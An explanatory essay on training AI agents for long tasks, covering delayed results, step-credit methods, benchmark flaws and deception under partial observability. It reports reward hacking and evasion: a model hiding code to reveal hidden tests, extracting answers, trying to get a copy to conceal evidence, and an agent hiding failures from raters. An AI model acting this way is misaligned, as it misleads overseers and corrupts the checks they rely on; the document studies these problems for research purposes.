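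If conditions can change in any way, delay multiplies the regret bound. The learner runs several copies of the algorithm in turn, so that each copy gets its own result before choosing again. With a constant delay of 99 rounds, it needs 100 copies, and each learns from only a hundredth of the rounds. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as is typical, the bound becomes ten times as large. Joulani and colleagues had matching lower bounds only for problems in which the learner also sees how the options it didn't choose would have turned out, so a different method might do better on other problems.

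Hosting lies somewhere between these extremes, since customers and prices change, but not at random from day to day. It also violates the encouraging result's assumption that how long an outcome takes to appear is unrelated to how good it is. The agent's savings show up within a day, but a damaged backup may go unnoticed for two years. Early outcomes are therefore too favourable, and a developer who treated the absence of reported problems as success would be training on a biased sample.

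### Rounds of correction in a year

Even if delay does no other harm, it limits how often a developer can correct the model. In each round of correction, the model acts, the results come in and training changes the model. At the pace of Cursor's five-hour updates, a developer could complete 1,752 rounds a year. If the results take a month, the developer can complete at most 12 rounds a year, and if they take a year, only one.

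The 39,000 runs with a command and the 39,000 without it could all happen in the same month, but they would still be only one round. A model that has unlearned one mistake will act in new ways and make new mistakes, none of which appear in the old runs.

Training can need many rounds of updates even for simple tasks. In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model learned household tasks in a text-based simulation over 300 updates. Each update took about 372 seconds, so the training run would have taken about 31 hours. The table shows how long 300 updates would take if the developer had to wait for real results before each one.

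| Time until results arrive | Rounds in a year | Time for 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1,752 | about 2 months |
| 1 month | 12 | 25 years |
| 1 year | 1 | 300 years |

A developer could overlap the rounds by starting new jobs every day and updating the model with whatever results arrive. The updates would then be frequent, but each would be based on the behaviour of a version of the model from a month or a year earlier.

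### Dividing the result among the steps

Most recent work tries to learn more from each result rather than shorten the delay. Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 that do this directly. Of the 42 papers that two researchers coded in detail for Zhang, 32 propose ways to handle cases where it is hard to check whether an intermediate step was right.

Tan and colleagues use hindsight. Their method, HCAPO, tells the model how a successful run ended and then computes how likely the model would have been to take each step if it had known. In theory, a step's credit depends on the ratio

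ρ = (probability of the step, given the successful outcome) / (probability of the step beforehand)

If the model would have taken a step 10 per cent of the time without this knowledge and 30 per cent with it, ρ is 3 and the step gets extra credit. In practice, HCAPO can't calculate the second probability well, so it compares each step's hindsight score with the average for all steps in the run, then adds the result to GRPO's ordinary advantage estimate.

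This helps less with harmful steps than one might expect. Tan and colleagues apply a "do-no-harm" mask that sets negative hindsight signals to zero in successful runs. In the earlier example, the command that switched off the alarm would not get the bonus but would keep its +1.29. The hindsight scores also come from the agent's own model, so if the model wrongly classifies some servers as idle, it will give a high hindsight score to turning them off.

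*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates the hindsight ratio without using the model's own assessment. If an action always leads to the same next situation, the ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. GraphHCA estimates these chances by combining all of a task's runs into one map, where runs that reach an identical situation share a point. A step's credit is the logarithm of the ratio. If the chance of success rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the credit is ln 1.5, or about +0.41. If it falls from 40 to 20 per cent, the credit is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, even if the run went on to succeed. The algorithm then compares this credit with that of other actions from the same situation and adds it to the credit for the whole run.

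So GraphHCA can penalise a bad step in a good run. But it needs several runs to pass through exactly the same situation, and a situation visited only once gets no step credit. Runs often share situations in a simulated kitchen with a few cupboards, but two three-week hosting jobs will hardly ever be in exactly the same state after the first few commands.

The household-task experiment tested GACA, a method that combines credit for the whole run with credit for single steps. Step credit is more precise, but it comes from smaller and noisier comparisons. GACA gives it more weight when the model's response was surprising, meaning that the model had given it a low probability. The weight is 75 per cent for a response of average surprise and 100 per cent for one at least twice as surprising. The idea is that surprise often marks a real choice between alternatives. However, it doesn't help identify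 mistakes the agent makes confidently.

An agent on a long job often has to summarise its work so far, because the full record no longer fits into the text it can handle at once. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the model cite in these summaries the turns that mattered, and gives the cited turns more weight in training. A model could exploit this by citing every turn, so Self-Credit compares the citations with those from other runs at the same task. Turns cited in at least two successful runs and no failed ones get the largest bonus. Turns cited in both kinds of run get no bonus, and turns cited repeatedly in failed runs but never in successful ones can get an extra penalty. The method assumes that each turn contributes independently to the result, so it doesn't account for harm that arises from a combination of steps.

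Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, have the agent judge its own progress before each action. Their method, Self-Guide, turns a positive judgement into a reward of 0.1 and a negative one into −0.1. Success at the task typically earns 1, so an agent that judged its progress positively 50 times would earn five times the reward for success. Wang and colleagues therefore introduce these rewards only after the judgements have had time to improve, and phase them out before training ends, so that the last stage of training rewards only the real result.

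Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more direct method. In its example, the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist during a long run, gets an error message and carries on. One such error among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint at that turn, such as a list of the available tools, which changes the probabilities the model gives to its next action. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. This corrects the faulty turn and leaves the others alone. But something has to notice the fault and know a better action, which is easy when there is an error message and hard when a faulty backup looks fine. Cursor doesn't report how much of Composer's improvement came from the hints.

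### What the gains amount to

Three of these methods have results for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on both ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a suitable product. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: new method | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
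| HCAPO | 77.6 | 91.4 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| GACA | 77.6 | 98.2 | 66.1 | 83.6 |
| Self-Guide | 83.6 | 95.3 | 65.6 | 80.5 |

GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld differs by six points between teams, so some of each gain over GRPO may depend on how well the team trained its GRPO baseline. GACA's paper takes its GRPO figures from earlier work. It also tests many saved versions of its own smaller model and reports the best one, which slightly inflates the result, though the last version did almost as well.

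GACA's controls are more convincing. With a smaller model, GACA reached 96.9 per cent on ALFWorld, while the best fixed mixture of the two kinds of credit reached 93.1 per cent. Randomly shuffling GACA's weights among the steps of each run lowered the result to 88.5 per cent. So it seems to matter which steps get the credit, although each figure comes from a single training run.

Zhu and colleagues report scoring up to 24.6 points higher than GRPO on ALFWorld, but at most 4.7 points higher than the best rival method that also assigns credit to steps. They also report gains on WebShop and on a six-by-six version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On BrowseComp-Plus, which asks questions that require many searches, Yin and colleagues beat the strongest rivals by 8.5 points with a small model and 5.6 with a larger one. The test set has 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions.

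All of these tasks are short compared with weeks of work. In GACA's experiments, an ALFWorld run could last at most 50 steps and a WebShop run at most 15. A batch of 128 ALFWorld runs, including the update to the model, took about six minutes. The result was available as soon as a run ended, and a program could check whether the agent had done the task. The experiments are good evidence that developers can divide credit for a result among a few dozen steps when the result is immediate and correct. They don't show what would happen with 300 commands and a result that came two years later, after a television programme had quadrupled the traffic.

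### More runs instead of finer credit

Agents may be able to learn tasks of this kind without step credit. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that training on final results alone has a worse reputation than it deserves because developers have tried too few runs per task.

A group teaches GRPO something only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n runs is mixed is

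P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent succeeds at a hard task 5 per cent of the time, a group of eight runs has only a 34 per cent chance of containing both successes and failures. Nearly all the other groups contain only failures. With 32 runs, the chance of a mixed group rises to 81 per cent. Small groups also give rare successes too much influence. When only one run in eight succeeds, every action in that run gets an advantage estimate of √7, or about +2.65, including the agent's mistakes.

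Earlier teams left hard tasks out of training because they had found that these tasks harmed it. The paper attributes the harm to small groups of attempts rather than to the tasks themselves. With small groups, hard tasks usually gave no training signal and occasionally gave a large, noisy one. With larger groups, they became the most useful tasks, because the model still fails at them after it has mastered the rest.

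The paper also discusses the risk that a model which practises a small set of tasks repeatedly can settle into a few habits and stop trying alternatives. Its remedy is to learn only from runs by the current version of the model and to penalise changes that take the model too far from a reference version. The researchers call the combination CANOPY.

They tested it on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps over dozens of turns, and a program checks the state of the apps at the end. A model with 14 billion parameters, trained only on whether runs succeeded, completed 86.9 per cent of the normal test tasks and 67.6 per cent of the harder ones. That was over 50 points better than before training and put the model at the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. The same principles raised a smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs,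 by 16.6 points.

The leaderboard entries use different models and supporting software, so first place doesn't prove that CANOPY's training method is the best. But the result is evidence against the view that agents can't learn dozens of steps from one number at the end. It also raises a question about the step-credit results, since some of them, such as GACA's, came from groups of only eight runs. A fairer test would give GRPO and the step-credit methods the same large number of runs and measure how much of the gap between them remains.

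Comparing repeated runs of the same task takes more runs as jobs get longer and harder. If 1 per cent of runs succeed, a developer needs about 160 runs for an 80 per cent chance of getting both successes and failures to compare. If the task is simulated and can be restarted at will, the developer pays only for the computing. For real hosting jobs, the developer would need about 160 shops similar enough to compare, and the job would fail at most of them.

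### How little a long run reveals

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, describes a more general problem, which is that reinforcement learning makes far less information available to a model per hour of training than learning to predict text does. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimates that the shift reduces this information by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

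A model learning to predict text is given the correct answer after every token, while a model learning from whole tasks is told only at the end whether it succeeded. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, and provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 5 per cent, it provides about 0.29 bits on average, because most runs fail and an expected failure provides little information. In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, runs averaged about 131,000 tokens, so pass-or-fail scoring would provide at most one bit per 131,000 tokens.

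The calculation gives a ceiling on how much a model can learn from the score, but it doesn't measure how useful that information is. Learning whether a job succeeded may be more useful than learning the next word in a careless forum post. Developers can also raise the ceiling by scoring partial success, such as by counting how many tests a program passes, although that gives some credit to programs whose whole approach is wrong. Reinforcement learning has plainly worked well so far. Ord guesses that it makes models very good at what they practise but adds less to their general abilities. If so, practice at long hosting jobs might produce an excellent hosting agent without teaching it much about following instructions elsewhere.

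In a companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published results to compare longer thinking with more reinforcement learning. Letting a model think for 100 times as long when it answers produced the same gain as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on how reinforcement learning scales are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. The information argument doesn't explain the poor returns by itself. A fixed handicap increases the computing needed for all training, but returns diminish faster only if the handicap grows, as it does when developers move to longer runs that still end in a single pass or fail.

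Methods that divide a result among steps are still subject to this limit, because they add no outside information. HCAPO and Self-Credit combine the final score with information already in the model, and GraphHCA pools the scores of several runs. Cursor's hints and the overseer's judgement in step approval do add outside information about what was wrong with a particular step.

### Precise credit for a wrong result

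Dividing the final score well among an agent's steps does not correct errors in the score itself. GraphHCA estimates the chance of getting a high score, and HCAPO looks for the steps that made a high score more likely. If the score is wrong, both will find the steps that led to the wrong score.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on tasks in which it had to rebuild features that an agent had deleted from working programs. The original tests determined whether it had succeeded. In one case, Composer used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled stored Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor discovered these shortcuts with monitoring tools. If nobody had noticed, GRPO would have given the decompiling the same credit as every other action in the run, whereas a method that was good at finding the decisive step would have given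 it more.

Better step signals may not expose such a mistake. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents on long tasks may rest on the same assumptions about progress as the signals used to evaluate them. If those assumptions are wrong, an agent can score well in both training and evaluation because of the same error.

Suppose the developer in the hosting job scores each run by the bill after three weeks. Moving the backups to cheaper storage helped reduce the bill, so a perfect method of credit assignment would fully reward that command, and the agent would learn to move the backups every time.

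## What checks at the end of a task miss

An agent trained that way would pass its check every time without cheating, because the bill really is a fifth lower, but the shop may not be able to restore its orders. To find out how often a pass means that the principal got what they wanted, someone has to re-examine work that passed, either more carefully or later. Researchers have done this mostly with software, because programming tasks come with automatic tests and public code repositories keep a dated record of every later change.

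### Would the maintainers accept it?

SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs from the previous section, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, but doesn't see the tests. To pass, its change must satisfy tests that the old code failed, without breaking tests that the old code passed.

In March 2026 METR published a study of how well passing automatic tests predicts whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, would accept a change. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. Most of the changes had already passed the tests. They came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub much as they normally would, without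 knowing who had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. This time, the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR treated 68 per cent as the best score anyone could expect, so a model whose changes they accepted 34 per cent of the time got an adjusted score of 50 per cent. On average, the maintainers' scores were 34.9 percentage points below the test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project.

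The agents' success rate was still about half of their test scores when METR loosened the standard to count any change that maintainers rated more than 80 per cent of the way to acceptable. METR did this because the maintainers might have been fussy about finishing touches. On average, they rated even the human-written changes as only 90 per cent of the way there.

Some rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes because they rejected many of the extra passes for poor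 code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

METR also converted both sets of scores into its time-horizon measure. Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes of human working time based on the test results, and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

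It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to be closing.

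METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise the work after feedback. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' work look better. The 24-point gap may not apply to newer agents or longer jobs, because nobody seems to have repeated the study with models from 2026 and the repairs were small, averaging about 17 changed lines in the human versions.

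### Tests that reject good work

A test can also fail a change that does everything the description asked for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems.

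In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For a problem in the project pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so an agent that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails immediately. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One of these problems came from a human change that fixed three faults in the mathematics library SymPy. The tests cover all three faults, but the description given to the agent mentions only one.

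The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, even if every problem that OpenAI didn't audit is sound. Epoch AI had earlier put the share at 5 to 10 per cent.

The audit also affects how to read METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 31 failed changes covering 27 problems, and found that valid work had failed the tests on only one problem. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests should be most common, and METR's sample was small and not random. If more good work fails the tests than METR assumed, the real gap is smaller than 24 points.

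OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training, which makes a pass less trustworthy. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. This knowledge can even help a model pass an unfair test. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

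OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew that advice after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict. Others check so little that an incomplete repair passes, and engineers picked this low coverage as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks. Meanwhile, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

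Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a benchmark's average but still distort training. Suppose that in 100 runs a test wrongly rejects ten good repairs and accepts ten bad ones. The measured success rate is correct, but a developer who trains an agent on these results penalizes ten good runs and rewards ten bad ones.

### Eleven hours or 270

When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard set-up. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

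METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it scores these runs.

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon (human working time) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measure of the model's abilities. If METR leaves out the cheating runs, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. If it counts them as failures, it may underrate a model that could have done some of those tasks honestly. This method also misses undetected cheating, which counts as success.

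METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But it warned that if a future model visibly misbehaved much less, this might mean it had learned to evade detection. Christiano saw the same ambiguity in training on faults that people discover late. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

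### After the merge

When a project accepts a proposed change (a *pull request*), it *merges* the change into its code. To the agent's developer, a merge seems like a better end-of-task check than a test, because a person may have approved the change. How good the check is depends on how closely that person reviewed the change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data include 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months.

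The usual warning signs barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid earlier work also fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

But people at the company were also reviewing less of the code. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. A steady merge rate is weaker evidence of steady quality if reviewers have become more lenient. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They call merges,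 reverts and follow-up fixes "short-horizon proxies", which can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not slower damage.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that humans typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests about 8 percentage points less often than other pull requests. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

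Some faults surface after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compared them with human ones in the same repositories. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human ones. If 10 per cent of human changes needed a fix, about 15 per cent of agents' changes would. At the time of the merge, the changes that would need fixing looked almost the same as the others. The clearest sign was the number of commits (saved sets of edits) in the pull request.

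*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make programs run faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did in ways the description didn't mention. Twenty-eight of the 30 came with tests, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the change had worked.

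### Does the code last?

Early changes to code may be a sign of flaws that reviewers missed. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that people did not modify agents' code sooner than human code in the same repositories. Other studies have reached different conclusions, partly because researchers measure code survival differently.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed 854,139 lines of code from 215 repositories in 88 ways. Code from assistants that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code regardless of the method. The result for Devin, an agent that works autonomously, depended on the statistical method. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But one edit can alter a thousand lines, so the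 lines aren't independent evidence. When they allowed for similarity within each repository, only three of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. Comparisons within the same repositories showed no difference.

Survival is also an ambiguous measure of quality because code that nobody has examined lasts too, as with the edits that Cursor tracked. The reason for a change may therefore be more informative than its timing. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Xia and Miller, who found that agents' code was changed about as often as human code overall but was corrected about 49 per cent more often. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the difference in corrections depended on how they classified the purpose of each change.

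A more direct test is to have agents build on their own work. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents' code carried over through 98 milestones and pass rates fell from 80 to 38 per cent. However, the later tasks might have been harder, which could also explain the drop.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations using 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents did each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agents' own. The task and the hidden tests were the same both times, so a difference in success should come from the inherited code.

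Across 1,996 such pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when they also had to pass all the tests from earlier tasks. In one sequence, an agent wrote code that split text into lines incorrectly. It solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but failed when it started from its own because it reused the faulty logic.

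Most of the damage came from faults that earlier tests could have exposed. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's own code already failed some of those tests before the next task began. Only 1.9 per cent of the tasks that started from such code ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did about as well starting from their own code as from the developers' code.

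This is encouraging for people who want better tests, but it covers only three small tasks, not months of maintenance. Evidence about people who inherit AI-written code is mixed. In a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, developers who later extended code written with AI help had no more trouble than others. A study led by He, which the same paper cites, found that open-source projects using Cursor sped up in the short term but became more complex in the long term.

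### Far more code, slightly more software

The owner of a software company wants merged pull requests for the sake of the final product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to trace the effect of AI tools closer to that product. Together, the tools raised commits by about 180 per cent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Output in lines of code was about 17 times as high.

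Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces where people download software. The number of new applications rose, but total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise in any of the marketplaces. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Both explanations fit the data.

Nor does the small rise in releases show that the code was bad. Demirer and colleagues attribute much of it to human work that AI hasn't sped up, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25. In a simple one-stage model that gives the two equal weight, total output is

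Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the work done by AI and H is the human work. If both start at 1, so does Y. Even if X becomes unlimited while H stays the same, Y rises only to 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. A developer who rewarded an agent for lines of code or commits could therefore see an enormous improvement in the score and very little in what the company ships.

### When a quick measure can stand in for a slow one

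Medical researchers face a similar problem. A trial that measures deaths may take many years, so researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker measurement such as blood pressure or tumour size. A surrogate is useful only if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on survival. It isn't enough that patients with better readings live longer.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the late 1980s showed how badly this can go wrong. People who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so it seemed reasonable to expect that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. But when researchers tested two of these drugs, patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of patients taking a placebo.

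A test score can fail in the same way. Suppose that an agent's score M is the sum of its real quality Q and a part G that it gains through shortcuts:

M = Q + G

Suppose an agent's test score is the sum of the quality of its work (Q) and the points it gains from shortcuts (G). Among agents that nobody has trained on this test, Q may vary a lot and G only a little. If Q has a variance of 9, G has a variance of 1 and the two are unrelated, then an agent that scores 10 points higher is on average 10 × 9/(9 + 1) = 9 points better in quality, so the test is a good way to choose between these agents. If a developer then trains an agent on the test and its score rises by 10 points, the old relationship predicts a 9-point gain in quality. But if shortcuts are easier to learn, the whole increase may come from G, leaving quality unchanged. Quality could even fall if the shortcuts do harm, such as deleting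 an error log.

METR's maintainer study has a mild example. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the test score rose, but the share of work that maintainers would accept hardly did. Both measures rose over the whole period, so the tests were still some guide to progress, but they were a much worse guide to how much of an agent's work a maintainer would accept.

A developer can validate a quick measure by training several versions of an agent in different ways, scoring each one, and waiting to see whether differences in score predict late results, such as the hosting agent's outages and failed restores a year later. This takes far fewer late results than training on them directly, because the developer only needs to learn how well the quick measure predicts them. But the developer has to repeat the comparison after training hard on the quick measure, since that training may have changed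 how well it predicts late results.

### Better checks

Developers can improve the check by adding hidden tests, giving graders a *rubric* (a detailed list of what good work requires), or having experts review the result. Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence for wider tests, since agents were at no measurable disadvantage when the code they inherited passed all earlier tests. They recommend that agents make sure those tests still pass before treating a change as complete, but the agents in the experiment couldn't see them. Showing agents the tests makes cheating easier, so developers then need other hidden tests to catch it.

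Expert reviewers can find problems that tests miss, as METR's maintainers did, but their reviews are expensive and inconsistent. OpenAI needed five or six engineers per problem to decide whether the tests were sound, and METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted. OpenAI still favours holistic grading by trained reviewers for some evaluations, but this grading costs too much to use as a training measurement.

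Models could do more of this work. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI used agents that could run tests and inspect the code. Their findings broadly agreed with the engineers', although the engineers found more tests with poor coverage. Rahman and colleagues asked three language models to judge why developers had changed code. The models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agree with each other, while keyword rules did much worse. A rubric could use such judgements to cover the faults that maintainers complained about, including poor style and damage to other code. There is less evidence on whether a high rubric score predicts fewer problems months later, or whether it still would after agents have trained on the rubric.

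Developers can also add end-of-task checks for failures that were discovered late. After one shop has lost orders, for example, they can end every later hosting job with a trial restore. These checks will cover more each year, but only for failures that somebody reports. The customers abroad never complained, so nobody would think to add a test for their problem.

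## Consequences the principal never sees

The people who rated the hosting agent didn't know that customers abroad had left. Raters usually make assumptions about results they can't see, and training treats those assumptions as if the raters had checked them.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs and training makes the preferred kind of run more likely. They assumed *partial observability*, which means that raters see only part of a run and guess the rest, whereas earlier theory assumed that raters see everything.

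### Rewarding what the rater believes

Let G(s) be the real value of a run s, including its side effects. The rater sees only o, which might be a bill, a log or a final report. From o the rater forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that s′ is what really happened. The value that the rater puts on the run is then

G_obs(s) = the sum over all possible runs s′ of B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

The rater prefers one run to another with a probability that depends on the difference between their G_obs values. Given enough comparisons, training recovers G_obs up to a constant and optimizes the agent for the highest average G_obs. This average is the agent's apparent value, J_obs, and the average of G is its real value, J. If the rater sees everything, J_obs equals J.

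Suppose a developer compares two hosting agents on 100 jobs each. The first succeeds in 60 and reports its 40 failures. The second succeeds in 50 and hides 25 of its 50 failures. If the rater counts every job without a visible failure as a success, the second agent appears to succeed 75 per cent of the time. The ratings used in training then favour the second agent by 15 percentage points, although its actual success rate is 10 points lower.

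A rater who is equally suspicious of both agents still ranks them in the same order. If the rater assumes that only 80 per cent of clean-looking jobs succeeded, the candid agent's score falls to 48 and the concealing agent's to 60. The rater would have to know that all of the candid agent's clean-looking jobs succeeded, but only two-thirds of the concealing agent's did. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how an agent behaves would give correct feedback on average, even without observing anything, but they call this case unrealistic.

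Suspicion works better if every successful job produces a confirmation that the agent can't forge. The rater then has no evidence about only the 25 hidden failures. If the rater gives each of these jobs a probability q of having succeeded, the concealing agent scores 50 + 25q, so the candid agent scores higher whenever q is below 0.4.

In Lang and colleagues' simplest example, an agent has to install two pieces of software and can suppress the error messages from the second installation. If the log contains nothing about that installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. The agent learns to hide errors if the rater is trusting, but learns to install the software with ordinary logging if the rater is suspicious enough. In simulations, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

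### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can overestimate a run by G_obs − G or underestimate it by G − G_obs. Lang and colleagues say that an agent shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with a reference agent, raters overestimate it more on average and its apparent value is higher. In the example above, raters overestimate the concealing agent by 0.25 successes per job and don't overestimate the candid agent. The definition doesn't require intent to mislead.

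The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which an agent reduces how much the principal underestimates its work but does worse work as a result. Lang and colleagues imagine a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but spends the whole hour proving how much they did. Similarly, a suspicious shop owner might end up with a hosting agent that writes accurate daily reports instead of testing the backups.

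Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Under this assumption, if one agent is truly the best but doesn't look it, and another looks the best but isn't, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first.

The reason is short. An agent's apparent value equals its real value plus the average overestimation minus the average underestimation:

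J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The agent that looks best to the principal has a higher apparent return (J_obs) than the agent that is actually best, but a lower true return (J). The difference J_obs − J equals E⁺ − E⁻, the principal's average overestimation minus their average underestimation, so the best-looking agent must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with a lower J is called overjustification.

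The theorem describes the result of unlimited comparisons, and real training stops earlier. Otherwise, it generously assumes that the rater's preferences are consistent and that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not on what the agent tells them. But the hosting agent also writes its own final report.

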